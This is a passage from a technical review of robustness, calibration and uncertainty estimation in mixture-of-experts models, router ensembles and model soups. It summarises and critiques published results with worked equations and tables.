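When trained with the usual method, the sparse network was less robust than the small dense one despite having more weights. An attack can succeed by changing which experts the router chooses or by causing the chosen experts to make errors. When Chen and colleagues trained only the routers against attacks, 76% of the attacks failed to change any routing decision, but more than half of those still produced a wrong prediction. Training the experts afterward made the routers less robust again. Chen and colleagues therefore alternated between the two, updating the routers with the experts fixed and then the experts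 with the routers fixed. This made the sparse network more robust than the small dense one on all three datasets and more robust than the full network on two.

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) used larger experts. They replaced whole residual blocks (two or three layers with a shortcut around them) or single convolutional layers near the end of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with sparse layers, usually of four experts each, and trained the models on CIFAR-100. The sparse layers added little or no robustness under ordinary training, but with adversarial training the best sparse models were clearly more robust than the dense baseline and about as accurate on clean images.

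The best models used two experts per image. Since each expert is as large as the block it replaces, this doubles the arithmetic in that block, which may explain some of the gain. Robustness improved as the total number of experts increased to eight, then declined, possibly because each expert received too little training data.

One result from Pavlitska and colleagues suggests that the router can be the weak point. Even with switch loss, a common penalty for uneven load, the router sent most images to a few experts. When the researchers switched the router off and sent every image to a single expert, some experts reached about 25% accuracy under attack, up to 7.5 points more than the dense baseline and more than the full sparse model. A network with one fixed expert has essentially the same architecture as the baseline, so its advantage must come from training. The researchers suggest that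 these experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial examples.

### Redundant experts and disagreeing members

If Puigcerver and colleagues are right about why V-MoE tolerates changes in routing, its robustness depends on redundancy, because the experts that the router might choose for an input have to give similar outputs. An ensemble, by contrast, estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among its members. Puigcerver and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy also reduces accuracy, since experts that learn the same function waste capacity.

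An ensemble avoids this conflict because its averaging weights are fixed at $1/M$. The routing term is therefore zero however much the members disagree, and the ensemble is no more sensitive than its members are on average. In a sparse model, experts that disagreed as much as ensemble members do would produce large jumps in the output wherever the router scored them nearly equally.

Experts could still disagree safely on inputs for which one of them clearly has the highest score. But the others seldom see such inputs in training, so their errors may reflect too little training rather than the difficulty of the input. When Pavlitska and colleagues used a penalty to spread images more evenly among the experts, no single expert did as well on the whole test set as the complete model. They attribute this to images that the router would not normally have sent to that expert.

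E3, the ensemble built inside V-MoE, may partly avoid the conflict because changing the input cannot move a copy of an image from one group of experts to the other. The two groups can therefore disagree without causing jumps in the output, while experts within each group remain similar. Puigcerver and colleagues attacked only ordinary V-MoEs, so their results don't show whether this works.

Tran Huu and colleagues propose smoothing the choice of experts instead. When an unchosen expert's score comes close to the lowest chosen score, their method gradually mixes that expert in, so the output doesn't jump when the two swap places. Most near-ties involve only two experts, so this usually means running one extra expert. They report better performance on language and vision tasks. The output still changes steeply between experts that disagree, because smoothing only spreads the jump over a short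 distance.

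## Uncertainty estimates from experts and routers

A sparse model scores its experts and runs several of them for every input, so an uncertainty estimate based on these scores or the experts' outputs would need almost no extra computation. Researchers have tried three signals: how much the experts' outputs differ, how evenly the router spreads its probabilities over the experts (its entropy), and how much the routing varies when the model chooses experts at random. These signals may not provide the same information as an ensemble, because each ensemble member learns the whole task, while experts learn different parts of it and the router only chooses among them.

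### Disagreement between complete networks

Disagreement is easiest to interpret when each expert is a complete network with its own prediction. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, studied such mixtures on driving scenes, where the task is to assign every pixel to a class such as road or tree. A gate, which does the job of a router, gives expert $e$ a weight $w_e(x)$ that depends on the image, and the mixture predicts

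$$p_{\text{mix}}(c\mid x)=\sum_{e=1}^{N}w_e(x)\,p_e(c\mid x).$$

This averages probabilities, as an ensemble does, and runs every expert on every image, so it saves no computation compared with an ensemble of the same networks.

For the first experiment, the researchers trained one expert on 6,132 highway images and another on 6,132 urban images. They then froze both experts and trained the gate on the combined data. As unfamiliar inputs, they used a further 1,421 images of scenes absent from the training data. Their "ensemble" was the plain average of the same two experts' predictions. This is a weak substitute for a deep ensemble, because half of its prediction for a highway image comes from a network trained only on urban images.

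They compared three uncertainty scores. The first was the entropy of the combined prediction. The second was mutual information, the entropy difference that ensembles commonly use to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The third was expert variance,

$$\text{EV}(x,c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\bigl(p_e(c\mid x)-p_{\text{mix}}(c\mid x)\bigr)^2.$$

On the unfamiliar images, the mixtures were better calibrated than the plain average on every measure except the largest gap in any one bin. Entropy, the score that depends least on disagreement between the experts, gave this advantage most consistently. Mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance did worst.

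The results on corrupted images depended on the measure. The plain average often had a lower ECE and Brier score than the mixture. To test whether uncertainty was higher where predictions were wrong, Pavlitska and colleagues measured the share of image patches that were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, over a range of thresholds. When uncertainty was measured by mutual information, the mixture scored 93.2% and the plain average 78.0%. With entropy, both scored about 79%, and a single network with Monte Carlo dropout scored 87.6%.

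A second experiment, on the Cityscapes dataset, was closer to a real ensemble because all the experts trained on the same images and differed in their starting weights. The plain average of two experts had an ECE of 1.7% and an NLL of 0.156, compared with 1.9% and about 0.160 for the mixture, and it segmented the images slightly better. Results with ten experts were similar. The gate seems to have helped on the first dataset because it could favour the expert trained on that type of road, which it could not do on Cityscapes, where the experts shared their training data.

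Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, used disagreement to predict when a text-to-image model would fail. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps, guided by a written prompt. Theirs was a sparse model built from four publicly available image generators. Normally, its first sparse layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts. EMoE instead sends each expert's output through the rest of the network separately, starting from the same noise each time. After the first denoising step, it compares the values $m_{i,d}$ that each expert's path $i$ produces in the middle of the network:

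$$\text{EU}(y)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\text{Var}_{i}\,(m_{i,d}),$$

where $y$ is the prompt and $D=81{,}920$ is the number of values. This needs one pass per expert, but only for the first step, so a service could reject a doubtful prompt before it generates the whole image. Unlike the earlier attempt with V-MoE's last sparse layer, EMoE separates the experts near the start, which leaves most of the network for the differences to grow.

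The researchers ranked 40,000 English captions by this score and measured how well the generated images matched them using the CLIP score, an automatic measure. The CLIP score fell steadily as uncertainty rose, but only from 31.58 in the most certain quarter to 31.22 in the least certain. The signal was much clearer when they translated 10,000 captions into Finnish, for which the average CLIP score was 16.4, compared with 31.4 in English. Expert disagreement distinguished Finnish from English prompts with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.543 for router entropy and 0.571 for DECU, an earlier uncertainty method for diffusion models.

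Disagreement also varied with individual words. "Pizza" is the same in Finnish and English, and 47% of the Finnish prompts that contain it fell into the lowest quarter of uncertainty, compared with 22% of the English ones. The model often drew better images for these Finnish prompts than for others.

Berry and colleagues did not include an ensemble of diffusion models among their baselines. They estimate that training one would take about 150,000 GPU-hours per member. Their experts were separate image generators before anyone combined them, so they are more like ensemble members than like the experts in most sparse models, which learn together.

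### Disagreement inside a sparse layer

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that measures disagreement among experts trained together. It works with LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by freezing it and training small matrices added to its layers. In CARE's version, each layer has 16 sets of these matrices, which serve as the experts, and a router that normally picks four per token.

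CARE varies that number. It adds experts in order of router probability until their total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a token with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and several small ones gets two experts, while a token with evenly spread probabilities gets the maximum of eight. CARE then computes the disagreement $D$, the weighted variance of the chosen experts' outputs divided by their mean squared size. If $D$ exceeds 0.55, it adds up to two more. The threshold is set so that the average remains four experts per token. The uncertainty score for a whole text is

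$$u=(1-w)\,\bar H+w\,\bar D,$$

where $\bar H$ is the router's average entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\bar D$ is the average disagreement, and $w$ is 0.5.

In tests covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and code, CARE detected shifted inputs with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.640 when always using four experts. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 53.7%, but the ECE also rose, from 17.5% to 18.6%. The gain in detection came from disagreement, which alone ($w=1$) gave an AUROC of 0.668, the same as the equal blend, while router entropy alone ($w=0$) gave 0.640.

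The comparison with ensembles is uninformative. It includes a "deep ensemble (proxy)" with an AUROC of 0.638, but Saliencro and colleagues do not define the proxy. They also write that the proxy improves detection, although its AUROC is below the 0.640 of the single-pass baselines.

Other published figures look odd too. DoRA, one of the baselines, is exactly 0.6 points more accurate than ordinary LoRA in all 24 comparisons, across two language models and questions on mathematics, code and common sense. The gap would normally vary between separate measurements. CARE's small improvement is therefore weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

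### Whether disagreement shows missing knowledge

Saliencro and colleagues argue that disagreement among experts, $D$, is epistemic uncertainty because it equals the variance of an ensemble whose members are the experts. The algebra is right, but it shows only that $D$ is a variance. Whether that variance reflects missing knowledge depends on why the experts differ. Members of a deep ensemble all learn the same task from the same data and differ by chance, so they tend to agree where the data determine the answer, but experts can differ even there.

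One reason is specialisation. Suppose that for part of a highway image, the highway expert gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the urban expert gives it 0.30. If the gate gives the highway expert 95% of the weight, the mixture's prediction is 0.92 and the expert variance is 0.19. If the gate weights the experts equally, the prediction falls to 0.63, but the variance also falls, to 0.11. The variance is therefore higher when the mixture is more confident in the correct class. Weighting each expert's squared difference by its gate weight corrects this, giving 0.02 and 0.11 respectively. Pavlitska and colleagues used the unweighted form, which may be one reason it did badly.

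Joint training is another reason, because it only loosely constrains each expert's individual output. If two equally weighted experts output 2 and 1, the layer outputs 1.5, and CARE's $D$ is 0.1. If they output 6 and −3, the layer still outputs 1.5, but $D$ is 0.9. Two models could therefore make identical predictions but have very different uncertainty estimates. The usual loss does not tie the size of the disagreement to what the model has learned.

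Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model learns, so a direct test of whether expert disagreement reflects it would add training data of one kind and check whether disagreement falls on inputs of that kind. Another test would compare the experts' disagreement with a deep ensemble's on the same inputs. None of these studies ran either test. The Finnish prompts are the best evidence that disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, but the training data are unknown, and the experts in that case had learned separately. EMoE's score is also an absolute variance, so it could rise just because an unusual prompt produces larger internal values.

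A score that ranks bad inputs higher is useful for filtering them out, whatever the cause of the ranking, provided that the score has worked on examples like the ones the model will meet. The cause matters when people rely on the score for inputs they could not test in advance, which is a common reason for wanting an ensemble.

### Random routing in language models

A sparse model can also represent uncertainty about which experts to use. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, first tried the simplest version of this on Granite, a small sparse language model from IBM. They replaced the choice of the K highest-scoring experts with random draws, one layer at a time. This lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy in the middle and later layers, but made the model much less accurate in the first two.

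The amount of randomness depends on a temperature $T$ that divides the router's scores before the softmax. For three experts with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top expert has a probability of 0.67 at $T=1$, 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and 0.51 at $T=2$. In one of Li and Wicker's methods, a small network predicts a separate temperature for each token, and the layer draws K different experts from the resulting probabilities. Training includes a penalty of $-\log T$, which favours high temperatures, so the router should concentrate probability on a few experts only where that improves the answers.

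Their other method learns a distribution over the scores themselves. For a token $u$ with ordinary router scores $l_0$, it draws

$$l=l_0+\Delta\mu(u)+L(u)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

A small network predicts the correction $\Delta\mu$ and the matrix $L$, which determines how much the scores vary and which experts' scores vary together. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(y\mid l,u)\bigr]-\frac{\beta}{2}\Bigl(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\|\Delta\mu\|^2-N-\log|\Sigma|\Bigr),\qquad \Sigma=LL^\top,$$

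where $y$ is the correct output, $N$ is the number of experts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the average scores stay at $l_0$ and each varies independently with a variance of one.

During training, the layer uses one random draw of the scores. In use, it draws 35, averages the resulting router probabilities and picks the K experts with the highest averages. The model still makes only one prediction. An ensemble over routes would pick experts for each draw and average the results, but Li and Wicker point out that a token could then need many more than K experts.

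They tested both methods on Granite, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, which have 3.3, 14.3 and 16.4 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model, froze it, and then trained only the new networks in the ten layers whose routing was most sensitive to noise. These are the results on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Routing | Granite: accuracy (%) | Granite: ECE (%) | Qwen: accuracy (%) | Qwen: ECE (%) | DeepSeek: accuracy (%) | DeepSeek: ECE (%) |
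|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal top-K | 74.6 | 25.2 | 80.4 | 12.7 | 80.2 | 16.8 |
| Random, one fixed temperature | 71.6 | 10.7 | 81.7 | 10.2 | 80.8 | 14.6 |
| Dropout in the router | 73.4 | 3.7 | 79.8 | 6.4 | 79.4 | 10.3 |
| Random router weights (SWAG) | 73.6 | 4.1 | 78.2 | 9.8 | 78.6 | 14.0 |
| Learned temperature | 73.6 | 5.2 | 81.8 | 2.2 | 79.8 | 6.0 |
| Learned score distribution | 74.0 | 1.5 | 80.2 | 1.4 | 80.0 | 5.4 |

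Learning a distribution over the scores gave the lowest ECE on all three models, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. There the method lowered Granite's ECE from 18.3% to 2.2%, but its accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%. Qwen's accuracy fell by about five points and DeepSeek's by two. The improvement in calibration was not always large. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, DeepSeek's ECE fell only from 23.7% to 14.6%.

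The choice of layers for the randomness mattered more than its form. With the learned score distribution, Granite's ECE was 24.2% when the first ten layers were randomized and 10.4% when the last ten were. Ordinary dropout in the ten most sensitive layers did better than either, at 3.7%. The gap between 3.7% and the best result of 1.5% may mean little, because the test had only 500 questions. With that many questions and predictions spread over half a dozen bins, chance alone would typically give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 3%.

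The comparison includes neither a deep ensemble nor ordinary temperature scaling of the answer probabilities. (The fixed temperature in the table applies to the router.) If Granite was overconfident throughout, its accuracy of 74.6% and ECE of 25.2% imply an average confidence of almost 100%. Temperature scaling might have corrected this error, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires random routing.

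Li and Wicker calculate that, for Granite, the learned score distribution adds only about 1.1% more FLOPs and the learned temperature 0.7%, with similar increases in memory.

The 2025 thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* also treats the routing decision as uncertain, but tests this less widely. A method published the same year by Dialameh and colleagues puts the uncertainty in the experts' weights instead. Li and Wicker say that this gives rich estimates but needs substantially more computation and memory. They did not include it among their baselines, so the two approaches have not been compared on calibration.

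### Router entropy on unfamiliar inputs

Li and Wicker also fine-tuned the models on OpenBookQA and tested whether they could use routing signals to distinguish its questions from others. The table compares their Granite result, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, with the earlier results.

| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC of router entropy | Alternative signal | AUROC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
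| Finnish prompts (EMoE) | 0.543 | Expert disagreement | 0.739 |
| Shifted questions (CARE) | 0.640 | Expert disagreement | 0.668 |
| Science, medical and law questions (Granite) | 0.652 | Variance of the learned scores | 0.749 |

Router entropy was the weaker signal each time. In the driving study, the gate's entropy barely differed between familiar and unfamiliar images.

A router's probabilities only compare the experts with one another. Scores of 5 and 1 give two experts probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and so do scores of −1 and −5. Even if low scores meant that neither expert suited the input, one of them could still get a probability near 1. Conversely, if Puigcerver and colleagues are right that experts with nearly equal scores give similar outputs, high entropy may mean only that the choice between them is unimportant.

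The variance of the learned scores helped most on subjects unlike OpenBookQA. For Granite, it raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.844 on medical questions and from 0.683 to 0.834 on law. On easy science questions, which resemble OpenBookQA, it did no better than normal router entropy (0.609 against 0.612). In the learned-temperature method, the temperature itself was close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.509, but the entropy of the probabilities it produced reached 0.743. Results for Qwen and DeepSeek were much the same.

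These results do not show that routing signals beat the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is the obvious alternative because any classifier, dense or sparse, already outputs those probabilities. Li and Wicker conclude that their variance is better than "standard predictive entropy", but their detection test uses the router's entropy.

### When calibrated experts make a calibrated mixture

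Another approach is to calibrate each expert in the hope that the whole model will then be calibrated too. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (ICML 2026) shows that calibrated experts are enough to keep the model calibrated under a broad class of distribution shifts if routing is hard, meaning that one expert makes the whole prediction. They are not enough if routing is soft, meaning that the model averages the experts' predictions.

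The hard case follows from a short calculation. Suppose the outcome $Y$ is 0 or 1, $r$ is the chosen expert, and every expert is calibrated on the inputs the router sends to it. Then among all inputs for which the model predicts $p$, the outcome 1 occurs with frequency

$$\sum_k P(r=k\mid p)\;P(Y=1\mid p,\,r=k)=\sum_k P(r=k\mid p)\;p=p.$$

If a shift makes the router use some experts more often, the first factor changes, but the sum remains $p$. This holds only if each expert remains calibrated on its own inputs after the shift.

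Soft routing can fail even when both experts stay calibrated. In this example, there are four equally common groups of inputs:

| Group | Expert A | Expert B | Weight on A | Mixture | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Expert A is right about every group. Expert B is also calibrated, because it predicts 0.4 for groups 1 and 3 and 0.7 for groups 2 and 4, which match the average frequency in each pair. The mixture predicts 0.6 for groups 1 and 2, which also matches their average frequency.

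If groups 1 and 3 become three times as common, both experts stay calibrated, because the groups that share a prediction from B keep their proportions. But group 1 now supplies three quarters of the inputs for which the mixture predicts 0.6, and the true frequency among those inputs is 0.7. The mixture's calibration depended on the mix of groups because two different combinations of expert predictions both produce 0.6.

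A hard router that sent groups 1 and 3 to expert B and the others to expert A would stay calibrated, but it would be less informative because it would predict 0.4 for three of the four groups. Its calibration depends on sending groups 1 and 3 to B together. If only group 1 went to B, the prediction would be 0.4 for inputs with a true frequency of 0.8.

An ensemble is a soft mixture with equal weights, so the same problem affects it. For example, the average of Rahaman and Thiery's temperature-scaled networks was underconfident even without distribution shift. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* proposes training on the calibration of the combined prediction, with more weight on difficult examples where the experts disagree. This improved the balance between accuracy and calibration on several image and text tasks. The method uses disagreement to identify where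 a mixture's calibration is fragile, without having to interpret it as missing knowledge.

The result applies most directly to mixtures of complete networks, such as the one for driving scenes. An expert in a sparse language model does not output probabilities that could be calibrated, and when K is above one, the layer also combines several experts. The favourable result for hard routing therefore does not show that most current sparse language models are well calibrated.

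### Ensembles of routers

Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, used several routers with one set of experts. Each router outputs weights for the experts, and the model uses the average. For classification, the mixture averages the logarithms of the experts' probabilities, so averaging the weights of L routers is equivalent to averaging the log-probabilities of L mixtures that share all their experts. As in an ordinary ensemble, the loss is then the average loss of the single-router mixtures minus a term for how much their predictions differ.

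They tested small networks with up to 32 routers and 2 to 32 experts on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), and two tabular datasets, on bicycle rentals and energy production. More routers lowered the validation loss on every task except SVHN, by about 10% on bicycle rentals and less on the other two. There was little gain beyond 16 routers. The predictions from different routers became more diverse, while each router remained about as good. However, the individual experts got worse, which cancelled part of the benefit.

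Rewarding the routers directly for disagreeing had no consistent effect on the loss, because the added diversity roughly offset the drop in each router's accuracy. Letting the routers learn to favour combinations of experts whose errors differ worked better, improving performance by about 5% on average on three of the four tasks.

Veselý and Jitaru conclude that the gains probably don't justify the computation needed for many extra routers, although they did not measure running time. Their routers were about as large as their experts, but a sparse language model's router is tiny compared with its experts, so extra routers could add much less computation there. They also ran every expert on every input and compared the model only with versions that had fewer routers or fixed equal weights, not with an ensemble of separately trained networks. Disagreement between routers, measured in the final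 predictions, would be a natural uncertainty score, but they tested only predictive performance, not calibration or behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

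## Model soups on ImageNet: accuracy, distribution shift and calibration

A model soup averages the weights of several versions of a pre-trained model, each fine-tuned with different training settings. It avoids both the repeated passes of an ensemble and the large memory of a sparse model. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the method in *Model soups* (2022) as an alternative to the common practice of keeping only the version that does best on held-out data.

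### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup gives every fine-tuned model the same weight. Averaging works at all because fine-tuning from shared weights usually leaves the models in one region of low loss, but a run with a very high learning rate can end up outside that region and ruin the average. The greedy soup, which is Wortsman and colleagues' main method, leaves such models out:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on a held-out validation set and sort the models from best to worst.
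2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model's weights with those of all the models already in the soup, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if the accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list ends.

Suppose four models, A to D, have validation accuracies of 80.0%, 79.6%, 79.1% and 78.0%. The soup starts as A. The average of A and B scores 80.5%, so B stays. The average of A, B and C scores 80.3%, so C is left out. The average of A, B and D scores 80.7%, so D stays even though it is the weakest model. The final soup is one network with the weights $(\theta_A+\theta_B+\theta_D)/3$. The procedure goes through the list only once, so it never checks whether C would have helped after D joined.

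The greedy soup is always at least as accurate as the best single model on the validation set, but not necessarily on new data. Wortsman and colleagues used 2% of ImageNet's training images for validation, because researchers normally use the official validation set as the test set.

"Model soups" also tests a learned soup, which finds the mixing weights by gradient descent on the validation set. This method requires loading all the models into memory at once, so it is hard to use with large networks.

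### Accuracy of 72 fine-tuned CLIP models

The main experiment used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with captions. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings, including the learning rate, number of passes over the data and strength of data augmentation. They tested the resulting models on ordinary ImageNet images and five shifted test sets. Two of these, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, also appeared in the V-MoE tests. The other three contain artistic renditions, sketches, and household objects in unusual positions. All the ensembles in this work average logits.

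| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup, separate weights for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup contained five of the 72 models. Compared with the best single model, it gained 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 under distribution shift. The full ensemble gained 0.81 and 2.94 but required running all 72 networks on every image. The soup achieved about four fifths of the full ensemble's gain on ImageNet and nearly all of its gain under shift. The greedy ensemble, whose members are also selected for validation accuracy, gained the most on ImageNet, at 1.52 points, but only 1.61 under shift.

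These ensembles are not the strongest kind, because all their members share one pre-trained model. *Asymmetric Duos* describes soups as often competitive with ensembles of fine-tuned models, but says they gain less than ensembles of models trained from scratch.

Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict accuracy under distribution shift. The second-best model was half a point behind the best on ImageNet but four points behind on the shifted sets. The uniform soup was less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet but had the highest accuracy under shift. The two accuracies are much less closely related among these fine-tuned CLIP models than among the classifiers that Abe and colleagues compared, so a developer whose soup matches an ensemble on ImageNet still doesn't know how it will do on unfamiliar images.

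One possible reason for the soups' robustness is that they stay closer to the pre-trained weights. Fine-tuning can make CLIP less accurate on shifted data, and an earlier method, WiSE-FT, recovers some of the loss by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Averaging several fine-tuned models can also bring the weights closer to the original ones. If five models have moved equally far from the pre-trained weights, in directions at right angles to one another, their average is only $1/\sqrt5$, or 45%, as far away, whereas an ensemble uses each model at its full distance.

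This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wortsman and colleagues found that the soups did better than any model WiSE-FT produced from an individual fine-tuned model. Applying WiSE-FT to the soups, which moves their weights toward the pre-trained ones, further raised accuracy on the shifted sets.

### Larger models and text tasks

The pattern was similar with two much larger image models. ViT-G is a Vision Transformer pre-trained on about three billion images, and BASIC-L was trained on pairs of images and text, as CLIP was. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 58 versions of ViT-G, 14 of which went into the greedy soup, and 20 versions of BASIC-L.

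| Pre-trained model | Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | Best single model on validation data | 90.72 | 84.38 |
| ViT-G | Greedy ensemble | 90.93 | 84.33 |
| ViT-G | Greedy soup | 90.94 | 85.02 |
| BASIC-L | Best single model on validation data | 90.83 | 85.63 |
| BASIC-L | Greedy ensemble | 91.02 | 86.20 |
| BASIC-L | Greedy soup | 90.98 | 86.40 |

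On ImageNet, the ViT-G soup and ensemble differed by 0.01 points, or five images out of 50,000. Under distribution shift, the soup was 0.69 points better, and its advantage was statistically significant on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. With BASIC-L, the two methods were close both on ImageNet and under shift. The benefit was smaller when fine-tuning started from a model pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a smaller and less varied dataset than CLIP's.

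Soups helped less on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of T5 and two of BERT, both older language models, on four classification tasks, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied with it in the other 10. The largest gain was from 82.7% to 84.8%, or about six more correct answers on a task with 277 test examples. Even these gains may be partly due to selection, because the researchers do not describe a separate validation set for choosing the models in each soup, and a greedy soup cannot score below the best single model on the data used to choose them.

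Uniform soups never beat the best single model on these tasks, and some failed completely. On CoLA, a grammaticality test where chance performance scores zero, the best BERT-base model scored 59.1 and the uniform soup scored 0.0. The search included learning rates up to $10^{-3}$, so the weights from some runs were probably too far apart to average well.

Later work has extended soups to larger language models. *Souper-Model* (2025) combined dense models at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on calls to software tools. At both sizes, a soup with adjusted mixing weights scored about 3% higher, in relative terms, than an equal average of the same selected models.

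In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) ran a more controlled test on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions in a single pass. They fine-tuned it four times, changing only the random seed. The four models averaged 92.1% accuracy and their soup scored 92.5%, a difference that could be due to chance on 743 questions. Khan and colleagues conclude that averaging seeds has no downside but does not measurably help. However, averaging two seeds of a version trained to cope with renamed answer options gained 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.7). Models that differ only in their seed may be too similar for averaging to help reliably, while Wortsman and colleagues got their best results from models with varied settings.

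Khan and colleagues also averaged four models that had each learned a different extra skill. The average kept 52% of the improvement that each model had made on its own skill. Six ensembles of the same models, each combining the predictions differently, kept between 26% and 54%. Averaged weights can therefore outperform an ensemble. Pooling the predictions probably weakened each skill because most members lacked it. The only kind of ensemble that matched the weight average used the most confident member's prediction, and it needed four or five passes per question.

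### When a soup has a higher loss than an ensemble

To explain why soups often come close to ensembles, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for two models. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be their weights and $\alpha$ the share given to the second model. The soup has the weights $\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$ and returns the logits $f(x;\theta_\alpha)$. The ensemble returns $(1-\alpha)f(x;\theta_0)+\alpha f(x;\theta_1)$. Both then multiply their logits by the same number $\beta$, which is equivalent to temperature scaling with a temperature of $1/\beta$. If $\mathcal L$ is the NLL, then

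$$\mathcal L_{\text{soup}}-\mathcal L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\bigl(\beta^2V-C\bigr).$$

Here $C$ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the path between the two models, $d^2\mathcal L_{\text{soup}}/d\alpha^2$. For each class $Y$, $\Delta f_Y$ is the second model's logit minus the first's. $V$ is the variance of $\Delta f_Y$ over classes drawn with the soup's probabilities $p$, averaged over inputs. A positive result means the ensemble has the lower loss.

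The derivation has three steps, shown here for one input and $\beta=1$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the soup's logits follow a curve, while the ensemble's follow the straight line between the curve's ends. If the curve is close to quadratic, the gap between line and curve is

$$f^{\text{ens}}-f^{\text{soup}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,f'',$$

where primes stand for derivatives with respect to $\alpha$. For example, if a logit equals $\alpha^2$, the line is at 0.5 and the curve at 0.25 when $\alpha=1/2$. The gap of 0.25 is one eighth of the second derivative, 2.

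The next step converts the gap in logits into a gap in loss. For small gaps, the loss changes by its gradient times the change in logits, so

$$\ell^{\text{ens}}-\ell^{\text{soup}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\nabla\ell\cdot f''.$$

Finally, the chain rule splits the curvature of the soup's loss along the path into two parts:

$$\frac{d^2\ell^{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}=\operatorname{Var}_{Y\sim p}[f'_Y]+\nabla\ell\cdot f''.$$

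The variance appears because the matrix of second derivatives of the NLL with respect to the logits is the covariance matrix of the softmax distribution. Solving for $\nabla\ell\cdot f''$, replacing $f'$ with the overall change $\Delta f$, and reversing the sign gives the approximation.

The curvature term favours the soup when the loss is shaped like a bowl between the two models, and it favours the ensemble when there is a hump between them. The variance term always favours the ensemble. With two classes, it depends on the soup's confidence $p$ and on $d$, the amount by which the logit gap between the classes differs from one model to the other:

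$$\operatorname{Var}=p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

For an equal average with $\beta=1$ and $d=2$, the variance term contributes $\frac18\cdot4p(1-p)$ to the loss difference. This is 0.125 when the soup's confidence $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.024 when it is 0.95. The term is small when the soup is confident or when the two models give nearly the same logits.

The ensemble has a lower loss than the soup when the loss curves upward along the path by less than the variance, and a higher loss when it curves upward by more. A variance term of 0.125 therefore does not mean that the ensemble's loss is lower by 0.125. If the logits change linearly along the path, for example, $f''$ is zero and the curvature of the loss equals the variance exactly. The soup and the ensemble then return identical logits and have equal losses.

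The toy network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ shows the effect of a hump. Suppose its output is the logit gap in favour of the correct class. For an input of 0.5, the networks with $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ both output 0.5 and have a loss of 0.47, as does their ensemble. Their soup has $a=b=0$, so it outputs zero and has a loss of 0.69. The variance term is zero because the two networks give the same output. The loss curvature at the midpoint is −2, so the formula predicts that the soup's loss is 0.25 higher than the ensemble's, compared with a true difference of 0.22.

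Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on ImageNet and the five shifted sets, using 21 pairs of CLIP models and mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They chose $\beta$ to calibrate the soup. When they excluded models trained with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the approximation correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error between the soup and the ensemble, and it usually predicted correctly which had the lower loss. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, it predicted the difference in error much less accurately.

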